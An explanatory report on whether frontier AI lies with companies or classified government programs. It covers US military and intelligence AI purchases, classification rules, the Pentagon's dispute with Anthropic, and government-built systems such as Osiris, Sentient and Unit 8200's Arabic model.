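# Whether the most capable AI is built by companies or by classified government programs

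## What would it mean for the frontier to lie inside government?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at a given time. Frontier developers are organisations that train such models from scratch, and those behind the publicly known models are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their customers include armed forces and intelligence agencies. People inside and outside the AI field tend to disagree about whether any government secretly has a stronger model.

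A user of LessWrong, a web forum with many readers in AI research, posted the question *Does the USG have access to smarter models than the labs*. The user reports that people in AI typically believe the labs, meaning the frontier developers, trained the smartest models in existence, while some people outside the field think the US government (USG) probably has more powerful secret models. The user asks for the best evidence either way, and for what future evidence would show that the situation had changed. The replies favour the labs, mainly because computing power and talent on that scale are hard to hide. One respondent grants that the government may well have less restricted versions of company models, but says this is "not the same as being ahead".

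The same reply dismisses the stories of secret models as hearsay passed between unnamed sources. The belief that no such models exist has a weakness too, since most people who work at AI companies would not have heard of a classified program if there were one. Much expert commentary takes the companies' lead for granted. A researcher from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told a congressional subcommittee that "frontier AI" meant cutting-edge general-purpose systems, and every example in the testimony came from a company. The researcher described the government's interest as understanding and monitoring what the companies build. The researcher had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, so the testimony has more authority about companies than about secret government work.

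### Four senses of having the frontier

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "have". An organisation can have the frontier in any of these senses:

- Training: it makes the most capable model, from raw data onwards.
- Holding: it has a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds a copy can run the model and modify it without the original developer.
- Access: it may use the strongest version, whether on its own machines or by sending requests to someone else's.
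- Control: it decides what gets built, and who may have it afterwards.

An invented example shows how training, possession of the weights, access and control need not all belong to the same party. A company trains the best model in the world in its own data centre. It sells a defence ministry a copy of the weights, which the ministry installs in a sealed facility. The ministry's analysts use a version that answers questions about weapons, while the public gets a version that refuses them. Parliament then passes a law requiring the company to get the ministry's consent before training a successor. The company still does all the training, both parties hold the weights, the ministry has better access, and much of the control has moved to the state. Either yes or no could therefore be a truthful answer to whether "the government has the frontier".

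Events in 2026 came close to this when the White House claimed a share of control over a model that a company had trained. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified* (2026) mentions reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, was using Anthropic's Mythos model before the public could, even though the administration had tried to ban Anthropic from government work. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an AI newsletter item, Anthropic had shared the model with 50 organisations, and the White House opposed its plan to add another 70. The White House cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. Anthropic had not said whether it would challenge the administration's authority to limit distribution.

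### How a frontier model is made

The frontier could lie inside government in one sense but not in another, partly because the stages of making and using a model need very different amounts of computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training as the stage in which developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and the training procedure adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but has not yet been refined.

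In post-training, developers then refine the base model by training it further on chosen examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The report rates this stage as needing a moderate amount of computing power and a lot of labour. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. Each request uses little computing power, but the total grows with the number of users and the length of the model's reasoning.

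Frontier developers publish few figures for the separate stages, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, has released measurements for Olmo 3, a family of much smaller open models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that pre-training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 1.05 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for one hour. The post-training specific to its reasoning version took about 97,000 GPU-hours, or 9% of the pre-training figure, and the post-training specific to its plainer instruction-following version took about 7,000. Most of the energy for the reasoning version's post-training went into generating long practice answers, which is the same kind of work as inference. The proportions at a frontier developer may differ considerably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains have come increasingly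 from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

The run that produces the finished model accounts for a small part of the computing used to develop it. Experiments, failed runs and other development work took 82% of the GPU-hours that Morrison and colleagues counted. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports a similar pattern in companies' spending. Final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. These are estimates of spending rather than computation, with wide error margins, and they cover only three companies.

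"Training compute" is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It normally covers only the final run, so it can be a misleading measure of effort. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5 had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5 but probably took more computing power to develop when experiments are included. A government that wanted to reach the frontier alone would have to pay for the experiments as well as the final run, unless it could learn from the companies which ideas work.

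An agency can acquire access to a model, or even a copy of its weights, at a tiny fraction of what training costs, because inference for government users needs relatively few chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the computing power that OpenAI used in December 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is a standard Nvidia AI chip), with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and development and inference for about a billion users. By a crude calculation, 100,000 government users would need fewer than a hundred chips' worth at that average rate, or about 9,000 if each used the model a hundred times as heavily as the average customer.

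### Classification levels, special access programs and Impact Levels

A classified program is government work whose content, and sometimes existence, is secret by law. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set out three levels of classification for the United States, based on the harm that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Under the order, officials may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government.

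Under this last condition, a model that a company trains with its own money and for its own purposes does not become classified merely because it is powerful or the company keeps quiet about it. An unreleased model, one that a company has trained and uses internally but has not offered to outsiders, is ordinarily a trade secret. A military variant is a company's model further trained or configured for a defence or intelligence customer, and work done on one under a government contract can meet the condition. The order bars indefinite classification but lets officials classify information for up to 25 years, so a program of 2024 could lawfully stay secret until 2049, even without the order's exemptions.

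When the three classification levels do not give some work enough protection, a handful of senior officials may create a special access program, which adds security measures such as special eligibility reviews, polygraph tests and cover. The order reserves these programs for information under exceptional threat and requires that the number of people with access be reasonably small. The Federation of American Scientists (2013), a policy research group, sorts the US Defense Department's programs by sensitivity. Officials may admit that an acknowledged program exists. The existence of an unacknowledged program is itself classified, though the department must still report it to Congress. Only eight senior members of the congressional defence committees may learn of a waived program, the most sensitive kind.

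*Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, bars any special access program from starting until 30 days after the defence committees have received notice of it. The Secretary of Defense may leave particular information out of the committees' reports if including it would harm national security, but must then give it to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. According to a note in the code, the requirement for annual reports on these programs ended in December 2021, but the advance notice requirement remains. A secret AI program could therefore be legal while almost every member of Congress knew nothing about it, so general silence from Congress is weak evidence that there is none. Cost alone would not rule out such a program, since special access programs have included multi-billion-dollar weapons projects such as the abandoned A-12 naval aircraft.

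News reports about military AI more often mention Impact Levels, the Pentagon's tiers for cloud computing. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's information technology, defines four of them in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

| Impact Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public information, and non-public information of low sensitivity |
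| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which the law or government policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |
| 7 | The most highly classified systems; an informal label with no definition in the guide |

The guide stops at Secret and leaves missions above that level to other Pentagon policies. An earlier edition had a section on cloud services beyond Level 6, but its editors removed it "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. Breaking Defense calls Impact Level 7 "a semi-official term". Impact Levels 6 and 7 both appeared in the Pentagon's announcements of 1 May 2026 that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to deploy AI on its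 classified networks.

An Impact Level is a grade for the information and the network, not for the model's capability. DISA requires Level 6 services to run on dedicated infrastructure, separate from the provider's other customers, and expects that infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial offering. The military could therefore be using much the same model as everyone else, even when a headline reports AI on top-secret networks.

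### Declarations and the declaration gap

A declaration is a state's formal report, under an agreement, of the facilities, computing power or models it has. A declaration gap is relevant activity that a state's declarations leave out, whether by permitted exemption or by concealment. A state can order companies to report if they build the most capable AI, and outsiders can check much of what they report against other evidence. If classified programs build it instead, the state would have to declare its own secrets, and its declarations might leave out the most capable systems in the world.

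Existing work on verification already allows for the harder case, in which governments develop the most capable AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers self-reporting and ways to check it, and assumes that governments play a major role in AI development and that the states trying to cheat would be well-resourced. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes inspections for undeclared clusters of AI chips, but acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to find data centres that are underwater or otherwise hidden and well guarded.

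### Three candidate answers

The evidence has to decide between three places where the most capable model might be.

The most capable AI might be a commercial model that anyone can pay to use. Armed forces would then buy roughly what an ordinary firm can buy, perhaps with fewer restrictions and on separate machines. A state could cover the frontier in its declarations by listing a few companies' products and data centres.

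The most capable AI might be an unreleased model inside a company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, asserts that the best AI capabilities in the world are in undisclosed models available only to company staff, and calls this a loophole in the government's testing and access. There is at least one well-known precedent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 an experimental, unreleased OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. Mythos was a borderline case in the spring of 2026, since dozens of outside organisations had it but the public did not. If the most capable model is an unreleased company model, the frontier is secret but still commercial, and the government may know as little about it as any other outsider.

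The frontier might also lie in a classified program. A government could have trained a model from scratch that beats every company's, as the outsiders in the LessWrong question suspect. It could also have taken a company's weights and trained them further until the result was more capable than anything the company itself had. A military variant that only refuses fewer requests, or answers questions about submarines better, would give the government better access without advancing the frontier in training.

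## What do armed forces and intelligence agencies buy from AI companies?

A government that secretly had a better model than any company would have less reason to buy the companies' models, so what armed forces and intelligence agencies buy is evidence about what they already have. The most useful case is the United States, whose government buys from several of the leading AI developers. How strong this evidence is depends on what the government bought and whether a secret model would have been useful to the people who needed one.

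### Purchases from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Microsoft supplied US intelligence agencies with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a system isolated from the internet. GPT-4 had been on public sale since March 2023, so the agencies got it more than a year after the public did. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, reports that Anthropic had worked with the Central Intelligence Agency and Australia's Office of National Intelligence since at least late 2023.

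In July 2025, the US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and AI Office gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). The companies were to help develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a task over several steps.

The $200 million was a ceiling. Poulson found that, as of March 2026, the government had formally committed only about $2 million on OpenAI's contract. A separate contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, had brought the company $3.5 million for "AI platform training". Even if the Pentagon spent the full $800 million allowed under the four contracts, that would be about a sixth of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI alone spent on computing for research and development in 2024. Sums like these can pay for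 adapting and running existing models, but not for developing a new frontier model.

Other totals are higher. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counted more than $5.8 billion earmarked in the last fiscal year for nine AI firms' work with the Pentagon. That figure covers all of the firms' work for the department, so it is a poor measure of spending on frontier models.

Most military users access AI companies' models through GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for its workforce of about three million. At first it offered only a government version of Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are approved for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. The portal passed one million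 users within two months of its launch (Department of War, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*) and had reached 1.7 million by the end of August (Fortune 2026).

The military versions do not seem more capable than the commercial ones. The Department of War advertised its edition, ChatGPT Mil, as "a familiar commercial experience" for document-heavy work such as planning and logistics, with some features to follow. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the product on 9 February, more than six months before it became available.

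An unnamed US official said in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems. The official complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil or connect other software to it. This is one person's experience, and the Pentagon claims that its staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the portal. Still, the complaint would be surprising if the government's AI were years ahead of what companies sell.

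In February 2026, Anthropic was the only AI company whose models were available on the Pentagon's classified networks, and only through third parties, according to Reuters reporting in iTnews' *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks*. OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for AI on its Secret and more highly classified networks. News reports that day, such as Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026), listed seven companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI) and Reflection, a startup that makes open models. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* adds an eighth, Oracle.

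An official told the Miami Herald that some of the companies in the eight agreements had active contracts, while others had only made agreements, with formal contracts to follow. The Pentagon would not disclose what it was paying each company. Amazon and Microsoft had long worked with the military in classified environments, and Newsmax could not establish whether the new agreements changed much for them. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department was not telling Congress or the public how it used the tools.

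### What the contracts contain

Announcements of this kind contain little detail. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, which the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents cover the four awards of July 2025 and later amendments. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and the tools the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks are based on these prototypes.

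All four agreements provide for the companies and the Pentagon to exchange information. The companies may receive test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they brief the Pentagon on how well frontier models perform and how they expect the technology to develop. They also forecast the risks of coming models, so that the department can "avoid strategic surprise". This wording implies that the Pentagon thought the companies knew more than it did about where the frontier was and where it was going. A secret program elsewhere in government might not have shared its knowledge with the Pentagon, but the department was at least paying for information that such a program would already have.

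OpenAI's amendment of 27 February lets the company place its engineers in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. The government blacked out the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight" and also withheld the descriptions of several products and services it had added to the contracts since 2025. The redacted passages could conceal work on unusual military variants, but are unlikely to conceal a new frontier model because the contracts involve so little money.

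In one disputed contract clause, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a more obedient model rather than a more capable one. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a request for "minimal refusal rates", meaning that the model should rarely decline what users ask, in a version of the contract that the government had released. OpenAI maintains that this version was a draft and that it rejected the language before signing. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed version, but hours later told it to disregard the confirmation.

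OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes some of the company's terms for classified work. Under these terms, the military uses the models through a cloud service, and OpenAI keeps control of the safety software around them. The company does not supply versions without safety training or install models on "edge" devices, meaning machines in the field such as drones. Its own security-cleared staff take part in the deployment.

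On 2 March, OpenAI added in an update that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. Poulson points out that OpenAI's contract with Cyber Command was active at the time. This doesn't contradict the update, because Cyber Command and the NSA are separate bodies, but they have shared a commander and are less separate than OpenAI's wording suggests.

The public record of spending has gaps too. The Pentagon makes many of its AI purchases through Other Transaction Agreements, which are exempt from much of ordinary procurement law. These agreements do not appear on USASpending.gov, the main public site for federal spending. According to Poulson, the Trump administration has also been phasing out anonymous access to the database that used to be the main place to find them. An unclassified purchase could therefore go unnoticed for months, as the Cyber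 Command contract did.

### The plan to train models on classified data

Until 2026, models on classified networks could read secret documents but did not learn from them. An analyst could give the model a report and ask a question about it, and the model's weights would be the same afterwards. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing a change. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* gives the outline:

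1. The Pentagon first tests how well the models do with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.
2. An accredited data centre, approved for classified work, receives a copy of a company's model.
3. The model trains there on classified data, for example surveillance reports and battlefield assessments.
4. The result is a version specifically for military use, separate from the company's commercial product.

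The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. It is unclear from the official's account who would own the resulting weights. This matters more than who owns the data, because training would store some of the secrets in the weights. The model would then probably qualify for classification, so a company might own it commercially and still be unable to take a copy out of the building.

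Secrets inside a model are also hard to restrict to particular users. Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, a policy research group in Washington, warned that a model might reveal secrets such as an agent's name to military users without the necessary clearance, according to a Greek summary of the report, myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*. A document system can check a reader's clearance before opening each file, but a trained model mixes what it has learned from all its files. The simplest safe rule is therefore to limit the model to people cleared for everything it was trained on.

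The plan would bring the government closer to holding model weights, since the copy would sit in a facility approved for classified information. It would do less to help the government train its own models, because the military version would start from one that a company had already pre-trained. The additional training might make that version much better at reading satellite images or intelligence reports, but when the company released a stronger model, the Pentagon would have to repeat the training on the new model or let its version fall behind.

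The official described discussions rather than a running program, and Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* also treats the report as unconfirmed. The Pentagon's announcement of the May 2026 agreements covers deploying models and does not mention training. If the plan went ahead, the most secret AI in the US military might well be a modified commercial model.

### The Anthropic dispute

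In early 2026, just as a war was starting, the Pentagon banned the company that supplied the AI on its classified networks and had to find a replacement. The ban tested how much the military depended on one company and showed what it turned to instead.

Anthropic held one of the four $200 million contracts and was the first frontier developer to deploy models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Its Claude models supported the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data-analysis company Palantir that the US military uses for targeting. Vincent reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later said it was a mistake for the department to have been "solely reliant on one model".

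The Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed about who decides what the military may do with a model. According to Senator Warren's office, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth published a memo on 9 January 2026 under which the department would contract only with AI companies that permitted "any lawful use". Existing suppliers had to renegotiate. Anthropic refused to give up its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

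An Anthropic executive had raised concerns about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, according to a court opinion quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*. This alarmed the department and the contractor that supplied it with Anthropic's software, who feared that Anthropic might disable the software and endanger soldiers' lives.

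On 27 February President Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain, and a formal determination followed on 3 March. Hegseth called Claude a "significant supply chain risk" whose removal was necessary for national security. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. Congress had written the legal powers used here with sabotage and compromised products in mind. Using them against an American company over its contract terms is one of several ways a government can put pressure on a frontier developer.

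The ban did not immediately stop the military from using Claude. The US attack on Iran began on 28 February, the day after the announcement. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing campaign, including for "target identification". Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren, and he said he did not know. A company that trains a model and sets the terms for its use may still be unable to see what a military customer does with it.

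Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk in terms of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she found that enforcing contract terms in good faith did not meet that definition. She also held that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking in public, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that she granted a permanent injunction.

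The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). This case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Two of the three judges held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to decline certain tasks. They had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

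The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in California, because the two laws define the risk differently. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not bar other parts of the federal government from using it. Anthropic has since challenged the Washington ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with deployed copies of Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers. The court relied instead on the company's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates. Even a customer whose copy the developer could not alter would need the developer for the next version, and would be subject to any limits the developer had trained into the model.

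The replacement took about seven months. The 180-day deadline passed around the end of August. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reports. Some classified work was therefore still running on Claude after the deadline, though Michael said Maven's work had moved "months ago". Around the beginning of October a spokesperson told MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

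It is unclear how literally to take that statement. According to news reports earlier in the year, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model. Either the NSA has also stopped using the model, or the spokesperson meant something narrower.

Every replacement officials have named came from another company. Newsmax reported that OpenAI's February agreement effectively replaced Anthropic's, and DW, the German broadcaster, reported in May that ChatGPT and other companies' systems would replace Claude on classified networks. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok faster than either. His comparison is not neutral, because he had a dispute to justify. His solution to relying on one company was to buy from several, because "every month this industry changes".

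### How much do the purchases say about a secret model?

In the spring of 2026, the Pentagon was at war and had publicly declared its existing AI supplier a danger to national security. It still kept using the banned model for months while it brought in two of the company's competitors. If it had secretly had a better model that it could give ordinary users, it would probably have deployed it then, especially since those users were already on classified networks.

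A likelihood ratio measures how strong such evidence is. Here it is the probability that the Pentagon would buy commercial models and replace one with others if no better secret model exists, divided by the probability that it would do so if one does. The numbers that follow are invented and only illustrate the method.

Suppose there is an 80% chance of seeing this record if no better secret model exists. The chance is below 100% because even a government with no secret model might have bought less, or used a weaker system of its own. Suppose also that a secret model would be in wide military use, and that if one existed, the chance of seeing this record would be only 8%. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.08 = 10 in favour of no such model. For someone who began with a 10% belief in a secret model, the starting odds were 1 to 9. Dividing those odds by ten gives 1 to 90, or about 1.1%.

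This argument is weakest in assuming that the government would use a secret model widely. A tightly held program would not serve ordinary users, so the government could keep buying from companies for them. A special access program must stay small, and a targeting platform like Maven has too many users. Putting the secret model there would reveal it to soldiers, contractors and eventually adversaries. Its owners might prefer to let regular forces make do with ChatGPT. The officials who buy from companies might not know about the program, and those who did would have to talk in public as though they did not. Michael's remark about relying on one model would then be true of the systems he was free to discuss.

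Under this assumption, the record is almost as probable with a secret model as without one, say 70% against 80%. The ratio falls to about 1.1, so the purchases are almost no evidence against a secret model. Most people will be unsure which kind of secret model to expect. For someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that it would be tightly held, the average probability of the record with a secret model is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.576. The ratio is then 0.80 / 0.576, or about 1.4.

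| What a secret model would be like (all numbers invented) | Chance of this record if it exists | Likelihood ratio against it | Belief in it, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly in wide use | 8% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 80% likely to be tightly held | 58% | 1.4 | 7.4% |
| Certainly tightly held | 70% | 1.1 | 8.9% |

The objection therefore makes the inference much weaker. Other invented numbers would change the ratios, but we would still learn little from the purchases about a program that only a few people could use. A longer list of contracts does not solve the problem either. Multiplying the ratios together as if each purchase were separate evidence would be a mistake, because a single fact, that a secret program does not serve ordinary users, would explain all the purchases.

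The purchases suggest that any secret model is tightly held. In the middle row of the table, that case accounts for about 97% of the remaining probability of a secret model. The purchases are also evidence against the popular idea that the military runs on technology decades ahead of the public's, since 1.7 million of its people were using versions of Gemini on an official portal. A small group could still have a strong model for codebreaking, cyberattack or research, but to protect the secret, its owners would be giving up most of the model's military value, including its value in a war.

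Far less is public about what the intelligence agencies buy than about the Pentagon's purchases, although a secret government AI group would most probably be in one of those agencies. The contract papers come from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, and OpenAI's published terms exclude agencies like the NSA. The reports about the NSA and Mythos are therefore stronger evidence than another contract for office software would be. The NSA is one of the more likely places to find a secret model, yet it reportedly wanted Mythos, which comes from a company that the administration was trying to ban.

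An agency with something better might still want Mythos, if only to study it or to learn what other customers could do with it. If the reported use is twice as likely when the NSA has nothing better as when it does, which is again an invented number, the 7.4% in the middle row falls to about 3.8%. This adjustment relies on press reports about one agency and one model.

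## What AI systems have governments built themselves?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies also build their own AI systems. The publicly known ones include chat assistants for analysts and soldiers, software that selects where to point spy satellites, and a language model trained on intercepted Arabic conversations. In most known cases, the underlying general-purpose model came from elsewhere.

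### Osiris and NIPRGPT

Osiris is an assistant that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) developed for the whole US intelligence community. The CIA's Open Source Enterprise, which collects information that anyone can find or buy, announced it in September 2023, and the unit's director declined to say which AI model it would use (SiliconANGLE, 2023). *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris by May 2024. It writes annotated summaries, and analysts can then question it in a chat.

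Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, told Bajak that Osiris used several commercial models, which he would not name. The agency was trying out all the major models without committing to any, partly because they kept overtaking one another. The CIA's own contribution was therefore the system around the models, including the material they draw on. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Ewbank, 2024) attributes much of Osiris's value to decades of human expertise and curated data. Ewbank, who was the CIA's deputy director for digital innovation until early 2024, stresses that Osiris does not produce finished analysis. Osiris's general ability is probably about the same as that of the commercial models it uses.

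Bajak also reports that in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, US agencies used generative AI in Sable Spear, an investigation of the Chinese fentanyl trade. A Silicon Valley contractor, Rhombus Power, supplied the AI and worked from unclassified data. The operation found twice as many suspect companies as human analysts had found alone. OpenAI and others were already publishing models that generated text in 2019, so the agencies were early users of the technology but were not ahead in building it.

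In June 2024, the US Air Force Research Laboratory launched NIPRGPT, a chatbot named after the Pentagon's unclassified network, NIPRNet. According to a launch report on the news platform Nordot, the laboratory ran open-source language models on its own machines and did not train them. The laboratory called the chatbot "an experimental bridge" while industry's products matured. Its chief information officer expected staff to build skills on NIPRGPT until "more powerful tools" became available.

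The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) explains that NIPRGPT used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. The model can then answer from documents it was not trained on. The Air Force cleared NIPRGPT for Impact Level 5 and banned classified data from it.

The Air Force never named the models behind its chatbot NIPRGPT. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* mentions reports that they included Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Those reports conflict with the launch account, which described the models as open-source, because neither company has published the weights of those models. The Air Force may have changed the models after launch. In December 2025 a spokesperson described NIPRGPT as "a set of commercial tools integrated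 by industry", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*.

More than 700,000 people across the Pentagon used NIPRGPT, the Air Force's own chatbot. The Army blocked it from its networks over cybersecurity and data concerns, and some AI companies argued that the Air Force was wasting money on its own system when it could buy theirs. The Air Force had planned to keep the chatbot running into 2026, but scheduled it to close on 31 December 2025, three weeks after the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil with a version of Gemini.

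### Sentient

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs US spy satellites, built a very different kind of system. Sentient is a research program to automate the choice of what the satellites observe. Analysts traditionally worked through a sequence in which they requested an observation, waited for the satellite to make it, processed the data and passed on the results. The National Reconnaissance Office's *NRO Key Talking Points* (2019), written in 2016 and since declassified, outline how Sentient was to turn this sequence into a continuous cycle:

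1. It takes in data from many sources and processes them.
2. It works out what the data mean and what information is missing.
3. It coordinates satellites and other sensors to fill the gaps.
4. It shows analysts the results and lets them take part throughout.

Another declassified paper, the National Reconnaissance Office's *Sentient Program* (2019), calls this "tipping and cueing". A detection by one sensor prompts another to look. For example, if a receiver picked up a ship's radio signal, the software would schedule a picture from the next imaging satellite to pass overhead.

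The NRO has confirmed that Sentient uses machine learning, but the public papers don't give the model's type or size. The talking points date from before the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's large language models, so the Sentient they describe was probably nothing like ChatGPT. The NRO may have added language models since. In May 2026 its director, Christopher Scolese, said that AI could make requests to satellites "conversational", according to the NRO's *AI revolutionizing NRO’s delivery of space-based capabilities critical to national security* (2026). The office had added more than 200 satellites in a few years, and this growth was going to exceed what human operators could manage.

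Comparing Sentient with company models of 2016 would not make much sense, because no company had the NRO's satellites to direct. Sentient could have been the best system in the world at its job even with ordinary algorithms.

### The Unit 8200 language model

The best-documented case of an intelligence agency training a large language model comes from Israel. *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, reported that Unit 8200 of Israeli military intelligence was training a model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, some of it collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. The unit wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about particular people. A researcher at Human Rights Watch objected that the training data came from people not suspected of any crime. The model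 was still in training in the second half of 2024, and it was unclear whether the army had deployed it.

Unit 8200 had first tried to use a company's model. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the army set up a team to adapt such systems for intelligence work, but OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let it install the model on an offline network. The project's leader, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, said another reason to build one in-house was that existing models could handle the standard Arabic of news and literature, but not the spoken dialects in intercepted calls.

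Transcripts of spoken Arabic are scarce on the internet, but the unit had millions of conversations. Even calls with no intelligence value were useful for training. One source described such data as "gold" for the model, giving the example of someone phoning to say they were waiting outside a school.

The project had data but made little progress until October 2023, when the war in Gaza brought in reservists who worked on language models at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. One security source said their knowledge had been "accessible only to a very exclusive group of companies worldwide". The Israeli developer AI21 Labs confirmed that its employees had also taken part during reserve duty.

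+972 Magazine does not report how many weights the model has or whether the unit started from an existing one. The amount of training text suggests a modest scale. Fanar, a Qatari model for Arabic, trained on more than half a trillion Arabic words, about five times as many as the unit's model. Nature Middle East calls that amount modest compared with global models, which train on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words).

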